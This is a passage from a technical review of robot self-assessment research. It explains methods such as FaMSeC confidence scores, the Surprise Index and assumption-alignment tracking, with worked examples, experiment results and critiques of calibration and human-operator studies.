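L is the logarithm of the odds of failure, and q is the probability of failure that the system predicts from the images. If the starting probability is 1 percent and q is 60 percent on the first trip, the estimate rises to 60 percent. A second trip with the same q raises it to more than 99 percent. The formula treats the two warnings as independent evidence, but the same shiny floor may have caused both, so repeated warnings can make the estimate too high.

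The researchers compared this planner with one that only counts past failures on each path. They ran all the tests in environments new to the robot.

| Test | Tasks | Completed, predicting failures | Completed, counting failures | Serious failures avoided, predicting | Serious failures avoided, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Robot on a building floor | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
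| Simulated car | 100 | 97% | 83% | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

Serious failures, such as collisions, were those the robot could not recover from even with help. When lesser failures are also counted, such as stopping for an obstacle that wasn't there, the simulated car failed to avoid 3 of 78 with the new planner and 17 with the old one. The new planner does better because it predicts failures and can turn back when it first sees a reflective floor, whereas a planner that counts failures has to crash in a corridor before it learns to avoid it. The real-robot results come from few trips, with a difference of three completed tasks in the maze and four in the building.

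Predicting perception errors as an intermediate step seems to matter. Rabiee and colleagues also trained a network to predict failures directly from whole images. It did about as well as their own system in the environment where it had trained, but much worse in a new one. Their own system identified both kinds of failure correctly more than 70 percent of the time in a new simulated environment. Most of its mistakes involved causes that looked very different from those in its training data.

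Other work supports the general approach. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) reports that a robot that used competence estimates collided with unfamiliar obstacles far less often than one that didn't.

### What the methods need and whether they help operators

SRI's analysis requires access to the agent's networks, and the learning algorithm determines which measures are available. It needs no examples of failure, but this also means its scores aren't tied to actual success. Introspective perception can work with any perception software, as long as the robot can find out when that software was wrong. The route planner also needs a person to signal failures during training.

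Some of SRI's results may be possible without looking inside the agent. Charles River Analytics' *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths* describes an experiment in which the ALPACA team recovered an agent's strategies by grouping the paths it took. Grouping paths works only if different strategies produce visibly different behavior.

There is no good evidence that either method helps a human operator make decisions. SRI's Frogger experiment had mixed results, and in the route-planning experiments the robot used the estimates itself. An operator would presumably have had fewer rescues to carry out, whether or not anyone read an explanation. UT Austin also aimed to give people understandable evidence for the robot's assessments, but neither of the two papers tested that.

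SRI has published the toolkit's code, which is easy for other researchers to try because it works with RLlib, a popular library of more than 20 reinforcement learning algorithms. The perception work could have reached industry through partners at the Renault-Nissan-Mitsubishi alliance. UT Austin's *Introspective Autonomy* lists a Nissan autonomous vehicle among the project's test platforms, but the results in the two papers come from small wheeled robots, public datasets and simulated cars.

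## Machine self-confidence: the University of Colorado's work

SRI and the UT Austin team used a system's past runs to learn where it fails. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder instead have a robot simulate its next task many times and compare the results with what its user requires. They call the resulting scores machine self-confidence and their method of computing them Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC). The example of the doughnut truck and the motorcycle gang comes from their work.

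Andrew Hutchins, Mary Cummings and colleagues introduced the term in 2015, along with a display panel that showed operators how confident a machine was. Experts had to enter the confidence values by hand. According to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022), FaMSeC computes the values automatically, so nobody has to assign one to every situation the machine might encounter.

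### Who paid for the research

The idea is older than DARPA's CAML program. Matthew Aitken wrote a master's thesis on it at Colorado in 2016, and *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) presented a version of the framework a year before CAML began.

Israelsen and colleagues, who bring the group's work together, acknowledge support from a NASA grant for early-stage research, DARPA contract HR001120C0032, the defense contractor RTX, a gift from Northrop Grumman, and the Center for Unmanned Aircraft Systems, which the National Science Foundation and member companies fund jointly. They don't say which source funded which results. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* acknowledges only the DARPA contract, so its experiment is the part of the work that most clearly depended on DARPA.

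The contract was probably part of CAML, although neither paper says so. G2Xchange, a website that tracks federal contracts, labels the next number in the series, HR001120C0033, as CAML. Israelsen and colleagues also take their account of CAML's evaluation metrics from a report on "competency awareness" by Rebecca Russell of Draper, an engineering company that worked with the Colorado group. But adjacent numbers don't prove that two contracts belong to the same program, and the four CAML contractors that Military & Aerospace Electronics listed in 2019 include neither Colorado nor Draper. Either way, FaMSeC is a university project that DARPA joined partway through.

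### The five factors

FaMSeC divides confidence into five factors, each with its own score.

| Factor | What it measures | Example for the supply robot |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Whether the likely results meet the user's standard | Will it arrive within an hour? |
| Solver quality | How good the plan is compared with one from stronger planning software | Did it have enough computing time to find the safe route? |
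| Model quality | How well the robot's predictions match reality | Is the mud as shallow as the model assumes? |
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the programmed task is the one the user wants | Does broken medicine count as a failure? |
| Past experience | What earlier attempts at similar tasks suggest | Have other robots got stuck near this outpost? |

Israelsen and colleagues have worked out only two factors in detail, outcome assessment and solver quality. Both take the robot's model of the world as given and use numbers that its planning software already produces. The other three factors concern whether people built the right model, which is much harder to score.

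Engineers can use standard statistics to measure how well a model's probabilities fit records of real trips. But a robot on its first trip has no records, and a neural network or simulator may have no explicit list of probabilities to test.

Alignment with user intent requires both correctness and coverage. The rewards in the model are correct if they rank outcomes as the user would, and engineers can check this by adapting existing methods that infer people's preferences from their choices. Coverage means that the model includes everything the user cares about, and Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for checking it. For example, if the model omits the medicine's temperature, adjusting the rewards will not make the robot keep the medicine cold.

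Past experience is hard to score because someone has to decide which experiences are relevant. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices lead the motorcycle gang to ambush trucks instead of chasing them over long distances. The doughnut company's designers don't know about this change, but another company's trucks may already have encountered the ambushes. A useful score would have to take that experience into account, even though it comes from a different truck carrying different goods.

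Researchers have not settled on a way to combine the factors into one number. Israelsen and colleagues suggest reporting them side by side or reporting the lowest.

### From simulated trips to a confidence value

Outcome assessment starts with a simulator that includes chance events, such as a wheel slipping or the gang turning left. The software runs the robot's plan through it many times and records an outcome z for each run. The user sets the lowest acceptable outcome, z\*. The software then calculates how far the runs exceed the standard and how far they fall short of it, averaging over all N runs:

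U = (1/N) × Σ max(zᵢ − z\*, 0)

L = (1/N) × Σ max(z\* − zᵢ, 0)

confidence = (U − L) / (U + L)

Confidence is 1 if every run beats the standard, −1 if every run falls short, and 0 if the excess and the shortfall balance. U and L are called upper and lower partial moments. The method comes from finance, where analysts use it to weigh an investment's possible gains against its possible losses.

Suppose the supply robot has to arrive within 60 minutes and the software simulates ten trips. Eight arrive early, by 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 1 minutes. Two arrive late, by 10 and 30 minutes. The early minutes add up to 60 and the late ones to 40, so U is 6 and L is 4:

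confidence = (6 − 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.2

The robot in one of the group's experiments would have reported this as "fair" confidence. If the user extends the deadline to 75 minutes and the robot and route stay the same, nine of the same ten trips are on time. U is then 18.5, L is 1.5, and confidence rises to 0.85, or "very good".

The value is not a probability of success. Eight of the ten trips met the original deadline, but converting 0.2 to a scale from 0 to 1 gives only 0.6, because the two late trips were very late. An operator who read 0.6 as a 60 percent chance would be too pessimistic. When only success or failure matters, Israelsen and colleagues count the runs on each side of the standard and ignore the margins. This gives a ratio of 8 to 2, or the correct 80 percent. The calibration of this version is also easier to check, because it is a prediction of how often the robot will succeed.

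A score that accounts for margins can also hide important differences. A robot equally likely to be one minute early or one minute late has a confidence of 0, as does one equally likely to be an hour early or an hour late. A moderately positive score can mean probable small gains with a slight chance of disaster, or probable small losses with a slight chance of a huge gain. If the disaster is losing the robot, the operator needs to know which of these the score represents.

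Users often care about several results at once, so the group developed generalized outcome assessment. The user sorts all possible results into ranked classes and chooses the lowest acceptable one. The formula is:

ratio = Σ (z − z\* + 1)P(z) for z ≥ z\*, divided by Σ (z\* − z)P(z) for z < z\*

Here z is the rank of a class and P(z) is the share of simulated runs in it. Suppose rank 1 is a lost robot, 2 is a late delivery, 3 is on time with some damage, and 4 is on time and intact, and that 3 is the lowest acceptable rank. If one run in ten has rank 1, one has rank 2, three have rank 3 and five have rank 4, the top of the fraction is 1.3 and the bottom is 0.3. On a scale from 0 to 1, confidence is 1.3 / (1.3 + 0.3), or about 0.81. The added 1 makes runs that only just meet the standard count in the robot's favor.

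A good robot can still have low confidence if its task is hard. In 10,000 simulated runs on one road network, the gang caught the doughnut truck slightly more often than the truck reached its goal, so confidence was below zero. The truck was using the best possible policy. Confidence rose on networks with more escape routes.

In these examples, designers wrote the simulator's probabilities. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, instead trained a neural network to act as the simulator. It learned from recordings of an agent taking random actions, so engineers can use it to forecast the results of any policy. Given only the starting state, it predicts each later state in turn until the task ends. Its predictions are partly random, so repeated forecasts differ and the software can count how many succeed. Acharya and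 colleagues tested it on two standard simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, with versions that added noise or hid some information from the agent. Israelsen and colleagues report that such networks can produce calibrated forecasts of success and failure.

### Telling a hard task from a bad plan

Outcome assessment can't show why confidence is low. In an example from Israelsen and colleagues, the truck's planning software stopped too early on an easy road network. Every simulated run scored below zero, so a confidence of −1 was correct, but a supervisor might have concluded that the roads were impassable.

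Solver quality helps separate these cases by comparing the rewards from the robot's plan with those from a trusted planner that uses much more computing power. The robot usually can't run the trusted planner in the field, so engineers run it beforehand on many practice problems and train another model to predict how well the trusted planner would do on new ones. For the truck, they used 341 randomly generated road networks. A score of 1 means the robot's planner is about as good as the trusted one, 0 means it is much worse, and 2 means it is much better.

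The score showed that a planner can be adequate for one map and not for another. On a network with 13 intersections, the trusted planner looked 9 steps ahead, and planners that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead did about as well. On a network with 45 intersections, the trusted planner looked 25 steps ahead, and only planners that looked 22 or 28 steps ahead matched it. Looking further ahead did not always help. On the larger network, a planner that looked one step ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked 4 to 19 steps ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the planners looking 4 to 19 steps ahead could foresee the gang well enough to hesitate, and lost points by loitering.

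### The Surprise Index and event-triggered assessment

A confidence value calculated before departure can soon be out of date. Repeating the assessment constantly would take a lot of computation, because each assessment simulates the rest of the task. The Colorado group has the robot run a check that needs little computation at every step, and repeat the full assessment only when something unlikely happens.

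The check uses the Surprise Index, which is the total probability of everything that the model considered less likely than what the robot observed. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the number of craters in view at a certain moment:

| Craters in view | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 30% | 14% | 5% | 1% |

If the robot sees two craters, the less likely results are three and four, so the index is 0.06. If it sees three, only four is less likely, and the index is 0.01. A lower index means greater surprise. With a threshold of 0.05, three craters would trigger a new assessment and two would not.

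The event-triggered algorithm works as follows:

1. Before the task, the software simulates it many times, reports a confidence value, and saves the predictions for each moment.
2. During the task, it compares each observation with the saved prediction. If it monitors several quantities, such as craters and dust, it uses the lowest Surprise Index.
3. If the index is below the threshold, it simulates the rest of the task from the robot's current position, using what the robot now knows. It reports the new confidence value and replaces the saved predictions. Otherwise the robot carries on.

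Even with a perfect model, about one in twenty checks of a continuous quantity would fall below 0.05 by chance. These false alarms waste computing time but do little other harm, because a new simulation with a good model gives about the same answer.

### The 2023 delivery experiment

*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to any of three destinations on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters damaged the robot, and too many of them ended the delivery. Dust disturbed its steering and often lay near craters. The robot could see 10 squares in every direction.

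The researchers compared three ways of choosing a destination. The first robot chose at random. The second assessed its confidence in reaching each destination only at the start, and went to the one with the highest value. The third started the same way but used the event-triggered algorithm with a threshold of 0.05, and could change its destination after a new assessment. Each robot attempted 100 deliveries in a world that stayed the same and 100 in a world where the obstacles moved after ten steps without the robot's knowledge.

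In the unchanging world, both robots that assessed their confidence made significantly more deliveries than the one that chose at random, and they did not differ from each other. In the changing world, the event-triggered robot made significantly more deliveries than either of the others (p ≤ 0.0001 for both comparisons).

In a second experiment, the robot had only one destination. The researchers added obstacles partway through some trips and removed them later, and did the reverse on others. The algorithm lowered the robot's confidence when the task became harder and raised it when the task became easier.

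However, the robot's simulator used exactly the same rules of movement as the world it was driving in, including how dust would affect its steering. The robot's map could be out of date, but it could detect new obstacles and add them. For the supply robot, this would be like finding mud in an unexpected place while having an exact model of how its wheels behave in mud. The experiment shows that the algorithm can cope with an old map, but it did not test what happens when the model of the robot's own behavior is wrong.

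### Tests on a real robot

The group's next experiments came closer to that test. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) tested a Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot, in a 4-by-10-meter laboratory area. In some runs the robot drove over sandbags that its simulator included. In others, the simulator omitted the sandbags, or a cardboard box unexpectedly blocked the way. The researchers ran each condition 20 times in the laboratory and 20 times in simulation, where a patch of rough ground replaced the sandbags and a wall replaced the box.

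| Average Surprise Index | Accurate model | Unexpected rough ground | Unexpected blocked path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Real robot | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

All the differences were statistically significant, so the index detected that the model was wrong. This gives FaMSeC at least a simple measure of model quality, the third of its five factors.

If a model's predictions are exactly right, the Surprise Index for a continuous quantity such as position averages 0.5, and the lowest of several such indices can't average more than that. An average of about 0.9 means the predictions were much more spread out than the robot's actual movements. Wide predictions cause fewer false alarms, but they also make the check less sensitive. The real robot averaged 0.60 on unexpected sandbags, higher than a perfect model would score. With a threshold of 0.05, it might cross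 them without ever reassessing, although the index could have briefly dropped below the threshold despite the high average.

Detecting an error is also easier than correcting it. In the simulations that tested the whole algorithm, the robot had a sensor that could recognize the rough ground, which it then added to its model. In the laboratory, printed tags identified the obstacles, and cameras around the room gave the robot's exact position. A robot in the field that kept slipping for no known reason could detect that something was wrong, but its next simulation would contain the same mistake.

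The full assessment was also slow, taking an average of 46 seconds because it ran a detailed simulator ten times. Checking the Surprise Index took about 3 thousandths of a second. Higher thresholds kept the reported confidence more current but took more time because they caused more reassessments. Conlon and colleagues suggest that a Mars rover might justify a more sensitive setting than a food delivery robot.

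### What operators do with confidence reports

In the largest human-participant experiment that Israelsen and colleagues describe, 255 people recruited on Mechanical Turk supervised the doughnut truck. They looked at maps and decided whether to approve or cancel each delivery. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot for approving a run that ended in capture, and lost a little for canceling. Some saw reports of outcome assessment, solver quality or both, while a control group saw neither. The group that saw both reports completed significantly more deliveries than the others and reported slightly more trust in the truck.

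In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 participants guide a simulated robot past debris and craters. Participants could switch at any time between driving the robot themselves and letting it drive. They lost bonus points for failing, for giving up and for each move they made by hand, so they had a reason to let the robot drive when it was competent.

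Each participant did some tasks with a confidence report and some without. For about half the participants, the reports came from 100 simulations of each task. The others saw reports that the software chose at random, though nobody told them so. Separately, some participants had a robot that drove well and others had one that made half its moves at random.

Teams failed significantly less often with simulation-based reports than with none, partly because participants gave up on more tasks. The effect was weak, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of about 0.15 when calculated from the published figures, although Conlon and colleagues give 0.22. Their test also treated the tasks as independent, although each person did about eight, which makes the result look more certain than it was. They left the random reports out of this comparison, so it does not show whether people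 benefited from accurate information or were just more careful after any kind of warning.

The reports did not significantly increase trust. Ratings of the robot's capability rose slightly (p = 0.06), and ratings of its reliability rose even less (p = 0.25). People trusted the robot much more when it drove well. This is reasonable, since a report of low confidence should not make anyone trust a robot more.

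The clearest effect was on who drove: participants drove more when the robot reported bad or very bad confidence and less when it reported good or very good. Conlon and colleagues measured this by subtracting the participant's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total, so a trip with 30 moves by the robot and 10 by the person scores 0.5. Participants tended to follow the reports whether or not the reports were accurate, so a robot that overestimates itself could lead its operator into trouble the operator might otherwise have avoided.

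Some of the simulation-based reports may have had this flaw. Conlon and colleagues describe simulating only the good driving policy. If they used the same simulations for the robots that made half their moves at random, those robots reported far too much confidence.

There is much less evidence from real robots. In ten demonstrations, the Jackal stopped when a box blocked its path, reassessed, and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it around the box and handed back control, and after another assessment the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip. Israelsen and colleagues cite this paper as a study with human participants, but the only supervisor was Nicholas Conlon, its first author. He also had video from the robot's camera, and the reason for stopping in front of a box is fairly obvious without a confidence report. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir call the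 work a proof of concept and leave full studies with people to future work.

### Can a robot judge itself with its own model?

A serious objection to this approach is that it is circular. The robot predicts its success with a model of the world, and errors in that model are a common reason for failure. If the supply robot's simulator makes the mud too shallow, every simulated trip may succeed, and the robot will report complete confidence even though it will sink on the real trip. Running more simulations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

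Israelsen and colleagues raise the problem themselves. They compare it to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at something overestimate their ability because they lack the knowledge to recognize their mistakes.

Their first reply is that the factors check one another. A high outcome score deserves little trust if solver quality is low, and neither score deserves much if model quality is low. This reply holds only if all the factors work, and model quality, which matters most here, is much less developed than the two factors that depend on it.

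They also point out that the user sets the standard, so a robot can't appear more competent by replacing a 60-minute deadline with a 75-minute one. This prevents one way of overstating its competence but doesn't solve the problem of the mud, because the simulated arrival times still come from the robot's model. Israelsen and colleagues accept that both safeguards give only limited protection.

Their strongest reply is to compare the robot's predictions with what happens, using measures such as the Brier score, as in CAML's fidelity metric. This check works whatever is inside the robot's model, but engineers have to test the robot this way on trips like the ones it will face, before anyone relies on it.

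The published tests of the event-triggered algorithm did not measure how well the robot's confidence matched its actual success rate. The 2023 experiment measured the number of deliveries. In the 2024 simulations, Conlon and colleagues measured accuracy against a "ground truth" that was the robot's own assessment, repeated at every step with the same simulator. Their results show how closely occasional assessments can match those made at every step, but both could be wrong in the same way.

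The Surprise Index partly avoids the circularity because it uses observations that the model did not produce. But it can register the mud only after the robot reaches it, which is too late to help an operator who is deciding whether to send the robot. The software also checks only the quantities its designers chose, which for the Jackal meant its position. A robot that stayed exactly on course while the medicine overheated would report nothing unusual. Israelsen and colleagues concede that any autonomous system can at best detect what its designers built it to look for.

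## The US Navy's robot self-assessment project

The Colorado robots predict their success by simulation, so errors in the simulator can mislead them. Researchers on a Navy-funded project tried another method, in which programmers list the assumptions built into the robot's software and the robot checks each one as it works. The robot can then include the failed assumption in its warning, but only if someone listed it.

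The project is called SUCCESS, short for Self-assessment and Understanding of Competence and Conditions to Ensure System Success. The Office of Naval Research began funding it in 2018 with a MURI grant to Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Massachusetts Lowell, Brigham Young University and Tufts University. In *Project Is Funded with $7.5M Grant from U.S. Department of Defense*, Aguirre (2018) reports that the grant was worth $7.5 million over five years, including $1.2 million for UMass Lowell. The whole grant was about a third the size of the four CAML contracts that DARPA awarded the following year.

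Aaron Steinfeld, one of the researchers, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Autonomous systems need to predict, monitor, judge their own performance* (2018) that robots were ill-equipped to predict how well they would do a task, sense whether it was going well, or assess afterwards whether they had done it well. He also wanted robots to give reasons, so that a self-driving car, for example, might tell its passengers why it can't drop them where they asked.

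The team planned to use two Baxters, two-armed industrial robots with animated faces. In some tests, a robot would have to reach around obstacles during a search or handle objects to find out what was inside them. The most informative experiments on the team's methods used other robots and simulators.

Brigham Young developed the assumption-checking method. UMass Lowell worked on metrics and on experiments with people, and Carnegie Mellon studied how people can train robots and how robots can convey confidence.

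Tufts worked on predicting a robot's performance by simulation. *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (Frasca and Scheutz, 2022) describes a robot that samples possible results for a task and estimates its chance of success, its most likely point of failure and its completion time. Suppose the supply robot has a 95 percent chance of crossing the ground, then a 90 percent chance of finding the right door, and then an 80 percent chance of unloading without damage. Its chance of completing all three steps is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68 percent, and it is most likely to fail at unloading. The operator could send someone to the door to help it unload.

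### How assumption-alignment tracking works

The Brigham Young method, assumption-alignment tracking, first appeared in Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, four years into the grant. It works as follows:

1. Designers go through the robot's software and list what each part assumes. Mapping software may assume that the camera image is clear, while the software that steers may assume that the robot moves straight when told to.
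2. They write a small program, called a checker, to test each assumption.
3. The checkers run repeatedly, starting before the robot moves where possible. Together their results form a record of which assumptions hold.
4. The software compares the current record with records from past runs, including runs in which assumptions failed, and picks out the most similar moments.
5. It looks up how much longer than planned the robot took after each of those moments, and uses this to predict the current run.

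The software smooths each checker's results so that one bad reading doesn't dominate. In the team's experiments, the new value is 0.3 times the old value plus 0.7 times the latest result, which is 1 if the assumption holds and 0 if it doesn't. The value still changes quickly, falling from 1 to 0.3 after one failed check and to 0.09 after two in a row.

To predict the total time, the software uses this formula:

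predicted total time = t + p × η

Here t is the time elapsed, p is the planner's estimate of the time remaining if every assumption holds, and η is a multiplier from past experience. If the planner once estimated 20 more minutes and the robot took 30, η for that moment is 1.5.

Suppose the supply robot has to arrive within 60 minutes. After 10 minutes, its planner estimates that 30 remain. It has four checkers, and the software finds three similar moments from past trips:

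| Moment | Camera image is clear | Robot moves at expected speed | Robot moves straight | Obstacles stay still | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Unknown |
| Past trip A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Past trip B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Past trip C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The distance between two moments is the sum of the differences between their values. Trip A is 0.1 away from the present, B is 0.2 away and C is 0.4 away. If the software weights each trip by 1 divided by its distance, the weights are 10, 5 and 2.5. The predicted arrival time is 10 + 30 × 1.5 = 55 minutes based on trip A, 70 minutes based on B and 85 minutes based on C. Only the prediction based on A meets the deadline, and A has 10 of the total weight of 17.5, so the predicted chance of success is 57 percent.

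The planner alone would have predicted arrival after 40 minutes, with plenty of time to spare. The operator also learns that the robot is moving more slowly than it should, which suggests mud or a failing motor rather than a dirty camera.

Designers can add measures of progress, such as average speed so far and the share of the distance traveled. These measures give little information about the cause of a problem, but they can reveal problems that no checker covers.

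### Tests in mazes and on a robot arm

Gautam and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a charger in a maze before a deadline, using an overhead camera that showed the whole maze. They ran the robot 41 times in each of four mazes while adding noise or distortion to the camera image, changing the robot's speed, or making it drift to one side. They used two mazes to provide the past experience and the other two to test the predictions.

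The more violations the checkers detected per unit of time, the longer the robot took. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.89 in every maze. The test favored the checkers, because the researchers introduced only faults for which they had written checkers.

The baseline used only the measures of progress. It predicted poorly near the start, when the robot had made little progress to measure, and improved later. The checkers gave useful predictions even before the robot moved. A version that used both did best overall.

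*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) added two more tasks. In one, a Sawyer robot arm had 300 seconds to arrange nine colored blocks on a table. It did 30 runs to build up experience and 30 as a test, and the researchers altered the camera settings in 20 of each. The other task was a simulated maze in which the robot's software could have wrong information about the walls, the available moves or the rewards. The researchers trained the predictor on cases with at most one such error and tested it on cases with two.

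Halfway through the allotted time, the predictions separated successes from failures well in all three tasks. They became accurate later in the second maze than in the other tasks because the robot there could sense only its immediate surroundings.

These experiments covered predictions before and during a task but not judgments afterwards. A robot can judge its result with a clock if the only standard is a deadline, but the supply robot would also need a way to tell whether the medicine had arrived intact.

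The method did not always work when conditions changed partway through a run. When the researchers added camera noise after 60 seconds, the version with only checkers lowered its prediction at once, while the version with only measures of progress took much longer because the robot had started so well. But when they damaged a wheel so badly that the robot went in circles, the software kept predicting success for a long time even though the checkers detected the violations. The drift was at least twice as bad as in any past run, so the most similar recorded moments came from milder faults that the robot had survived.

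In another test, a person moved each block just before the arm could grasp it. The checker that should have detected this movement malfunctioned, so the version with only checkers predicted success throughout. The versions that used measures of progress detected that the arm was making no progress and predicted failure within 30 to 40 seconds.

### How accurate the probabilities are

Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, measured the method's calibration using expected calibration error. They sorted predictions into ten bands by stated probability, found the gap between the average prediction and the actual success rate in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the band's number of predictions. Suppose one band has 60 predictions averaging 90 percent, with an actual success rate of 70 percent, and another has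 40 predictions averaging 30 percent, with an actual success rate of 25 percent. The error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5, or 14 percentage points.

They also report a ranking score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Version | Calibration error, simulated maze | Calibration error, robot arm | Ranking score, simulated maze | Ranking score, robot arm |
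|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 9.2% | 24.4% | 0.916 | 0.774 |
| With about half as much data again | 3.9% | 17.1% | 0.985 | 0.886 |
| Original, recalibrated | 0.7% | 1.8% | 0.911 | 0.774 |

On the real arm, the original probabilities were off by an average of 24 percentage points. A robot with a predicted 90 percent chance of success, for example, might have succeeded only two times in three. Recalibration, which fits a curve from predicted probabilities to observed results, removed nearly all of this error. But it needs results from additional runs, and it did not help the method distinguish good runs from bad ones.

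Cao, Crandall and Goodrich therefore trained a second model to estimate whether the first model's prediction was right. One of its four inputs is the distance from the current moment to the nearest past moments. A large distance means the robot has no similar experience to draw on, so this input could help with faults like the damaged wheel. The other inputs are the first model's stated probability, the share of the task completed, and the time used so far as a share of the predicted total. The second model's calibration error was 0.7 percent in the maze and 2.6 percent on the arm. Its scores for ranking right predictions above wrong ones were 0.94 and 0.95, which are not comparable with the scores in the table because those measure something different.

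All these figures combine moments from throughout the runs, so they don't show how accuracy differed between predictions made before a run and those made halfway through. The arm's results are also weaker evidence than almost 14,000 recorded moments would normally provide, because those moments appear to come from only about 60 runs, and moments from the same run are much alike.

### The cost of writing the checkers

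The software that drove the robot through the mazes took about 1,100 lines of code. The self-assessment software took more than 2,700, and the researchers confirm that it was more work. A team with a fixed budget might get more from improving the robot. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the trade-off may be smaller than it seems, because programmers who write tests alongside ordinary software often produce better software in less time. They did not test this hypothesis for robots.

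Fewer checkers may be enough. In the maze, the researchers tested subsets of the checkers, such as only those for the camera or only those for the motors. After a tenth of the run, every subset predicted almost as well as the full set. The camera checkers gave the most benefit for the effort, though this could easily be different for another robot. Extra checkers are still useful. During one run of the block task, the light changed slightly and the brightness checker reported a violation, but the checkers that counted the blocks reported nothing wrong, and the software correctly continued to predict success.

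A more basic difficulty is that designers can miss an assumption. Israelsen and colleagues at Colorado doubted that anyone could list every assumption, and the Brigham Young experiments include a missed one. When extra walls appeared in the second maze, one checker detected them immediately, but the prediction recovered two steps later because the robot was still approaching its goal. The robot then began to hit the walls. Nobody had written a checker for collisions, and the version with only checkers took about seven more steps to respond. A measure of progress that counted collisions responded sooner.

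Designers can also know about an assumption but be unable to check it. The team wrote no checker for whether the maze camera was in the right place, because this was too difficult. Developers who build a robot from other people's software may not even know what it assumes. Cao and colleagues suggest that the makers of widely used robotics libraries could publish each library with a list of its assumptions or with ready-made checkers.

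The operator gets a specific warning, such as "the camera image is noisy," and can use it to decide what to do, which isn't possible with only a prediction of 57 percent. In the Navy project, a programmer names each condition when writing the checker, whereas with BAE's MindfuL someone has to name each condition after the software finds it.

An assumption that the method reports as violated may still be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause. In the maze, the software estimated the robot's movements from the camera image, so camera noise often triggered a warning about the motors. An operator who read only that warning would have requested the wrong repair. The operator also has to work out which violation is responsible for a low prediction, because the method reports only a list of violations and a probability.

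### Metrics for self-assessment and for people's understanding

In 2022 the whole team contributed to a catalog of metrics, *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams*, by Norton, Admoni and colleagues. It divides an exchange between a robot and a person into four stages: the robot assesses itself, it communicates the result, the person interprets the message, and the robot observes how the person responds. The catalog lists 56 metrics, 13 of them for self-assessment.

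Some of the 13 metrics measure how good a self-assessment is. One is the difference between predicted and actual completion time. Another is forecasting time, the interval between the prediction of a failure and the failure, which matters because even a correct warning is of little use if it comes one second before a collision.

A third is the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how a robot's success rate changes as it turns down more tasks. The supply robot that succeeds on nine of ten gravel trips and one of ten mud trips has a success rate of 50 percent if it accepts every trip. If it recognizes and refuses the mud trips, which make up half of the total, the rate rises to 90 percent. A robot that refuses trips at random stays at about 50 percent however many it refuses.

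None of the 13 measures assesses calibration directly, as the Brier score does. The closest is a correlation between a robot's uncertainty and its performance, which can miss overconfidence altogether. If a robot estimates its chance of success at 90, 80 and 70 percent for three kinds of task but succeeds at 60, 50 and 40 percent of them, the correlation is perfect even though every estimate is 30 points too high.

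For people's understanding, Norton and colleagues propose three levels. Suppose a robot tells a worker that it probably can't pick up the large screw.

- **Perception** is whether the worker received the message. An experimenter can ask the worker to repeat it, as pilots do with instructions from air traffic controllers.
- **Comprehension** is whether the worker knows what it means, including which screw is the large one. Experimenters can count the follow-up questions or ask for ratings of clarity.
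- **Projection** is whether the worker can use it to anticipate what will happen. Experimenters can pause a task and ask what the robot will do next, or watch what the worker does about the problem.

A worker can pass the first two levels and fail the third. In one example from Norton and colleagues, the worker stands the screw upright to make it easier to grasp, but the screw is too big for the robot's gripper. They also separate confidence from accuracy at this level, because a person may form a clear expectation from a robot's wrong assessment.

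The catalog gives researchers a shared vocabulary, but it is not yet a test method. Norton and colleagues call it a starting point and say that some of the metrics have been little validated experimentally. A laboratory comparing two robots would still have to select a few of the 56 metrics, set the tasks and decide what counts as a good score.

### What people made of the robots' explanations

Project members also tested whether assumption checkers improve a robot's explanations. In LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, a robot with one arm had to pick up a screw and put it in a tray of gearbox parts. An experimenter interfered by emptying the screw bin, moving it, or putting the tray out of reach. The researchers filmed three versions of the robot:

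- The basic version reported only that it could not complete its task.
- The reactive version waited until an action failed, then named it. For example, it reported that it couldn't pick up the screw because it couldn't detect the screw.
- The proactive version used assumption checkers. It named the violated assumption, and the step this would prevent, before attempting the action.

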